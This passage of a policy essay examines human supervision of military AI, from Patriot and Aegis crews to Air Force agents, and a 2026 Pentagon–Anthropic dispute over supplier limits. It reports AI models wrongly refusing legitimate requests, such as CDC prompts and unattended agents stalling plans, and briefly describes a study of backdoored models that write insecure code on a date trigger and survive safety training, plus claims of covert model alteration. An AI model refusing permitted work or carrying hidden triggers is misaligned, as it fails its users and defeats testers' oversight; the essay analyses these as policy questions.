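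Kahn defends human judgment but calls having a human in the loop a false comfort. Kahn argues that militaries have never required direct control of every tool they use and sometimes forbid it. The Navy's flight manual tells F/A-18 pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" during a catapult launch but to watch it closely. What matters is that people use the system as its designers intended and within the law, which militaries can encourage through testing, doctrine and training.

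This is the better argument, but it requires the risk to be judged at an earlier decision. A commander can do that when releasing a weapon into an empty stretch of sea, but not when connecting a target-finding program to a stream of strikes on a city, because there the risk lies in each individual target. Somebody has to examine the city targets one at a time, using evidence that the program did not supply.

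### Patriot and Aegis crews

The same kind of machine can have very different supervisors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track threats by radar and can fire on them without human input.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic setting | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | The same |
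| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Prefers decisions by sailors |
| Identifying a radar track | Crews relied heavily on the system's answer | Several qualified sailors take part and can do the work by hand |
| Training | Emphasised rote drills and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warns that the identification equipment may fail |

When the Army first fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army judged the result a triumph. According to Hawley, the Army then became complacent, cut its crews' training and experience, and came to rely on the machine. A system's long success leads individual operators to rely on it too much, and the Patriot's history suggests that the same can happen to a whole service.

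The Army's habits mattered even when the controls left the final decision to a person. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified track.

It is harder to show that the Navy's approach is safer. The Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, killing far more people than the Patriots did. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as a case of sailors failing to accept a correct answer. They repeat the claim that Aegis had identified the plane as civilian, but the official record contradicts that claim. Part of their evidence that the Navy is sceptical is a manual written three years after the shootdown, which cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained. Under the manual, if time is short and an aircraft does not give the right electronic reply, sailors "must assume that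 the contact is an enemy". A crew that distrusts its equipment could still shoot down an airliner by following that rule.

After 2003, the Army accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, added checks to the decision to fire and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley wants instructors to give crews difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

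### Better displays and a second source

Many proposals for better supervision start by changing what the screen shows. A targeting display could show how uncertain the system is and when someone last looked at the building. The evidence for showing uncertainty is weak, since the experiments on uncrewed vehicles found no gain from it alone. The date of the last look is more useful, because it is a fact the reviewer can act on.

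Warnings work only while people notice them. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then stalled the plane and crashed into the Atlantic, amid so many alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, showed error messages so often that operators learned to ignore them. If half the entries on a target list carry a warning about old data, reviewers will soon learn to click past it.

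A stronger rule would block the approval if, for instance, the target's last image is more than 90 days old, until somebody attaches a new one or a named officer accepts the risk. Nobody has published a trial of such a rule in targeting. The rule would at least record who decided to go ahead, which the reported alerts in the Iran campaign may not have done.

A second source of information can help with errors that no display can reveal because the system has the wrong facts. Under the Navy's 1991 manual, a crew that gets no electronic reply from an aircraft should get as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at it. The benefit depends on whether the sources are independent. If two checks each catch 80 percent of errors and their failures are unrelated, only 4 percent of errors get past both. If both checks rely on the same outdated record, the second adds nothing and 20 percent get through.

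Checking a second source also takes time. If ten teams had to check each of 1,000 targets twice in a day, each team would have about seven minutes per check. If a force adds the second check without adding people or slowing down, it may get two hurried approvals instead of one.

### Monitoring the operator

Forces could also watch for signs that a supervisor has stopped supervising. The best-documented attempt to do this comes from cars. In the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles for a software update that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita could not yet tell whether the update had worked. American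 regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024 that also covered the update.

A headquarters could record how long each reviewer spends on a target, whether they open the original image and how often they reject a target. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be inattentive or may be working with an excellent system, so an auditor would have to recheck a random sample of approvals to find out which. In exercises, trainers could also add known mistakes to the target list and count how many the reviewers catch.

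Such records could make things worse if commanders used them to punish people, because reviewers who know that the software times them can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Armed forces have one advantage over Tesla, which did not require drivers to take any training with the update, in that a commander can order a reviewer to rest, retrain or hand over to somebody else.

### Limits and fallbacks

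Rules can also reduce the supervisor's work by confining a system to a place, a period or a type of target where its mistakes would do little harm. Designers can enforce such limits in two ways, both used in airliners. Airbus builds in hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing traditionally uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but allow an override. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that consistency and clear communication matter more than the choice between hard and soft limits.

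Boeing added software to the 737 Max that was meant to keep the plane stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment. A military force that relies on operators to take over from a failing system should therefore watch real operators try to take over, including those who learned on the previous version.

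Limits can also prevent a force from using its weapon. After the second shootdown of 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the rule in effect kept the Patriots from being used. It did no harm because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

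The right fallback depends on what happens if the system stops. When a targeting program fails, pausing the strikes is usually the safe course for civilians. A missile defence that pauses leaves its own side exposed, so its crew needs a slower method to fall back on. Either way, people have to practise the fallback. One explanation for the Air France crash is that automation had left pilots with too little experience of flying by hand. Similarly, a headquarters that does all its targeting through Maven could lose the ability to check a target without it.

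### Handlers and commanders

Two recent proposals would change the supervisor's role altogether. In one, Wood proposes a handler, modeled on people who work with dogs. The handler would learn a particular system's habits and decide which jobs suit it, instead of checking each output. Wood draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people judge whether to trust someone on four qualities: reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics. With machines, people tend to consider only the first two. Wood wants handlers to consider sincerity and ethics too, since a system that attacks less often because it avoids harming civilians may deserve more trust.

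The dog-handler model fits a robot or drone that stays with one unit. It is a poor fit for a platform like Maven, which has thousands of users who each see only a small part of its behaviour. Programs have an advantage over dogs because handlers of identical copies could pool their experience, but an update would make all the handlers' experience out of date on the same day.

Wood also wants people to eventually see these systems as collaborators instead of tools. This is in tension with Wood's view that the handler's role is valuable partly because it makes responsibility clear. People commonly share the blame with their collaborators, so an officer whose drone hit the wrong house could easily claim that the drone was partly to blame.

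Hepworth and colleagues model their proposal on the relationship between an officer and subordinates. They think "meaningful human control" implies micromanagement and will hold back more capable machines, so they want to replace it with "meaningful human command". This idea builds on mission command, an approach with Prussian roots that NATO and many Western forces have adopted. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result they want and how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates then decide for themselves how to achieve that result. The commander also sets rules, assigns roles and monitors progress.

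This describes how people may well have to work with large numbers of machines, since nobody can approve every turn that fifty drones make. But mission command relies on much that officers never state in their orders. A lieutenant told to stop enemy boats from leaving a harbour knows without asking that this does not permit shelling the school beside it. Hepworth and colleagues use Australian doctrine, which makes mutual trust and shared understanding conditions of mission command. They rate several of its principles as "Yes and No" for machines, depending on the context.

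Current language models can infer much more of a commander's meaning than earlier software could, but they still depend on the information they have. A model that mistakes a school for a barracks will apply the commander's intent to the wrong building, and a commander who monitors results would learn of this after the strike. Armies accept that risk with lieutenants partly because they have trained them for years and can put them on trial. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with an imagined operation, so there is no evidence yet of how often a machine under such command would go wrong. Beginning with supply or reconnaissance would be safer, because a commander can usually correct a mistake there.

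### What the Air Force wants before airmen trust AI agents

The US Air Force will face these problems early, since its plans depend on AI agents. Tucker reports that it needs new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions are the most concrete of the three. Somebody has to decide which databases an agent may open, which orders it may send and which steps must wait for a person.

Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, thinks the most powerful AI systems are becoming harder to explain, and wants to build airmen's trust in AI agents through leadership, culture and risk management rather than technical transparency alone, MeriTalk reports. This is realistic about modern AI. But leadership and culture also led the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system, so Air Force leaders would need good evidence about each agent before vouching for it.

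In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the general who ran the Air Force's battle network programmes, recommends restricting AI at first to narrow uses. In these uses, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, so they can second-guess the AI. An experienced planner would notice, for instance, if an agent sent a tanker aircraft to the wrong end of the country.

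However, intuition works best where airmen need the least help. As an agent takes on problems too large for anyone to hold in mind, the operator no longer has a rough answer to compare with the agent's. Cropsey's ambitions go well beyond the narrow uses. In the AFA panel *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Cropsey described the five-year goal as "high trust human machine teams" whose speed and lethality grow exponentially.

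Training could close part of the gap. War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* recommends teaching operators about human behaviour as well as AI, so they can recognise their own tendency to trust too much or too little. Balis and O'Neill also want commanders and operators to have training and experience in how to trust a model. For agents, this would mean showing airmen complete runs, including some where every step looked reasonable but the result was wrong.

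Competition will create pressure to loosen this supervision. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that experts at an Air Force conference in September 2026 warned that the service must work out how to fight fast and reckless enemy agents that may operate with less oversight. When an enemy agent attacks a network within seconds, the defending agent may have to act before anyone can approve it, so commanders will have to set its limits beforehand. The need for speed does not excuse skipping approval when choosing a building to bomb, because the building will stay in place long enough for someone to review the decision.

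## What suppliers may forbid, see and change after delivery

Commanders decide what an AI system may do in an operation, but its supplier may already have ruled some uses out. The supplier also depends on the customer, because its developers may be unable to see how people use the system on a military network. In 2026 this mutual dependence led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Court records from the dispute describe in unusual detail what a supplier can do after delivery, though they cover only one company's arrangements.

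### The supplier's means of control

Suppliers usually start with a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts by contract. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. A supplier in that position learns of a breach only if somebody tells it. It can then sue or stop selling, but both take far longer than most military operations.

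Monitoring software can enforce a policy directly. In the commercial version of Claude, it detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, it only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores, but they might still help an inspector inside the government if one were assigned to read them.

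Refusals that developers train into a model remain whatever network it runs on. They are crude because they depend only on the wording of a request and any attached documents. A request to match phone numbers with addresses looks much the same whether the people are foreign agents or American protesters, so training strict enough to block one may also block the other. In 2025 Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

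Control of updates gives a supplier only limited power over a model it has delivered. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on a Pentagon network. To update it, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. The supplier can still decide what to offer next, which matters more to a customer that wants new models within 30 days of release. If a model ran on its supplier's own servers, the supplier could change it or switch it off at any time.

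Anthropic's staff respond to feedback and requests from the Pentagon, but they cannot view prompts and do not run or supervise its evaluations. A supplier could bargain for engineers with security clearances and access to the network to work beside the users. These engineers would see some of the real use, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from describing it to most of their own company.

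### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare applied throughout.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also wrote that Claude might collect more about Americans than the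 user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

Defense Secretary Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy on January 9, 2026, in the Department of War's AI strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he redefined "responsible AI". In its 2020 principles, the Pentagon had called for AI that was responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth asked instead for models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon's AI office had to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

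Defense One counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove, but Hegseth's own list of blockers doesn't include it. The change is subtler than abolition. The term "responsible AI" used to describe the military's duties, and now it partly describes what suppliers may not ask for. Neither of the new requirements concerns how often a model makes mistakes in military work.

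### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a security risk and the second treats it as essential.

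Amodei replied in public on February 26. He said Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

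The war on Iran began the next day, and Central Command used Claude in it, although the Pentagon had just called Claude's maker, Anthropic, a risk to national security. The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

Two days earlier, Michael had argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, wanted a role in approving operational decisions, had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. The last complaint was about a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to another software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

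Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December, when Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Commanders have reason to dislike this requirement, because it would give a company a say in their decisions and because in missile defence there would be no time to call. But the exception would have applied only to uses that the contract otherwise prohibited.

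### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Lawfare's Roger Parloff explains, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled on one designation in California, and three D.C. Circuit appeals judges ruled on the other in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
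|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it | Restrictions it trained in have stopped government tasks |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, two to one |

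The wording of the laws explains part of the split, since "any person" covers an American company more easily than "an adversary" does. It does not explain why the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motive.

During the California case, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that this left only "trust" as a reason to single out Anthropic. The government's lawyers said the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Lin objected that nobody had explained why pre-deployment tests would miss this.

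Testers could easily miss a hidden behaviour if they did not know what triggered it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a particular year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Testers face this problem with every supplier, however, and Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude.

The appeals judges gave more weight to uncertainty. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Claude's replacements are black boxes too, so this cannot by itself justify excluding one company. The majority therefore also relied on the refused tasks and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It held that these events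 had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

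### From one supplier to eight

Even a complete victory in court would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. When Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, the order left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and it did. In May it went from one to eight suppliers of advanced models on its most highly classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, the Pentagon was about to make that move. But the government's distrust was not consistent. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos in the spring.

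The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers to prevent "AI vendor lock". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that having several suppliers also weakens each company's limits on use, because the military can take a forbidden task to another model. A company that refuses a use may lose the business without preventing the use. That weakens the practical case for refusing, but people who think the use is wrong still have a moral reason not to take part.

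Google had a similar experience in 2018, when it was supplying image recognition for Project Maven, then a small effort to sort through drone video. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon turned to other companies, and Maven grew into its main targeting platform. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly signed a classified agreement that permits "any lawful government purpose" but also includes some restrictive language. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how strict that language is.

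OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was not neutral, since OpenAI was taking business that Anthropic had just lost. A fair assessment of the layer would depend on who can read its alerts on a classified network and whether it can stop anything. The same is true of the risk scores in Claude Gov.

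The penalty for refusing military work has grown since 2018. Google's protesters objected that year to military work as such, and the company gave up one contract. Anthropic was willing to do almost all such work, but it told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Who should set the limits

Suppliers have a good claim to know where their models fail, because they have trained and tested many versions, including some they never released. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes". But this advantage shrinks on a classified network. After months of war, the Pentagon knows more than Anthropic about how Claude performs in a military headquarters. Anthropic knows more about what the next model will do, so neither can judge that model's military use well without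 the other.

Developers also bear some moral responsibility for uses they can foresee, and a government contract does not remove it. This supports a right to refuse work more strongly than a right to sell a system and then control what the buyer does with it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect "a private veto over lawful operations". "Veto" is a strong word for terms that the Pentagon had accepted for two years. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Both sides therefore accept that either party may refuse a deal, but they disagree about whether a company may sell with conditions and whether a government may punish one that insists on them.

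The best argument against suppliers' limits is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. Eight companies could also impose eight different sets of rules on the same headquarters. The difficulty with allowing any "lawful" use is that Congress changes the law slowly, and in secret work the government's own lawyers usually interpret it. For instance, American agencies already buy phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could read all of it, which no human staff could do. A law against such surveillance would protect people better than Anthropic's contract, because it would apply whichever model the government used.

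Commanders have a separate objection, that they cannot rely on a tool that might refuse. If a headquarters sends 2,000 requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 200, staff will get ten wrong refusals a day. These are easier to notice than wrong answers, and staff can respond by trying another model. A refusal does more damage when an AI agent is working unattended, because it can stall a plan that other units are waiting for. Testers could measure how often a model refuses realistic military requests and tell commanders the rate before they depend on the model.

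### Separating reliability from policy

Part of the dispute might be easier to settle if suppliers said which limits they would drop once a model became accurate enough. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare seems to be one of these, since Amodei defended it by pointing to what today's technology can do "safely and reliably". Greater accuracy would mostly not remove the reasons for the limit on mass surveillance. A better model might collect less data by accident, but the larger objection is to watching people at all, and a better model would do that more effectively.

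A contract can turn a limit based on reliability into a testable claim. Suppose a supplier finds that its model mistakes 3 in 100 unarmed people in video for armed ones. The contract could bar the model from autonomous weapons until an independent tester shows that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent trials without an error for each new model, by the earlier calculation. The Pentagon would get a limit that ends when the evidence is good enough, and the supplier would no longer decide whether it is.

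The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires testing and senior approval before fielding. But someone still has to set the maximum error rate, such as 1 in 1,000, and so decide how many wrongful deaths are acceptable. Engineers can report a system's error rate, but people who answer to the public should set the limit. The Pentagon has also cut its testing staff, so a supplier might reasonably doubt the test results.

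This also would not have answered Hegseth's main complaint, which was about who decides. As a compromise, the supplier could issue a warning that a named senior officer could override in writing. The supplier would have told the users what it knows, and the officer would be accountable for overriding the warning. A company that could not accept being overruled would decline the contract before any unit depended on its model. Surveillance would remain in dispute, because no test result can show how much of it a country should allow.

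### Inflated claims and dependence

Military buyers more often have the opposite problem, a supplier that promises too much. Their own leaders may also overstate what a system can do. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Raytheon factory that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged. GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements.

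A supplier's admission that its product is not ready is more believable than its advertising, because it can lose the company sales. Amodei's statement about autonomous warfare was such an admission, although Anthropic also markets itself as cautious. Other companies may have learned from the outcome to say less. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures could chill "professional debate" about the technology's risks. End users would be among those harmed, because they depend on developers' warnings.

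A buyer is better protected against inflated claims if it runs its own tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already compare each Claude model's answers with human ones before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. With eight suppliers, this testing takes roughly eight times as much work as with one.

Relying on one supplier was also a weakness. On March 5 the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products, but ten days after the deadline classified work was still being moved off them, perhaps partly because of the litigation. Having more suppliers reduces the harm if one leaves. But operators still have to learn each model's weaknesses afresh, so the models are not interchangeable even if the connections between programs are standard.

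The eight models also do not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, which supplies Maven. Switching models inside Maven is far easier than replacing Maven, because staff have built their procedures for choosing and checking targets around it.
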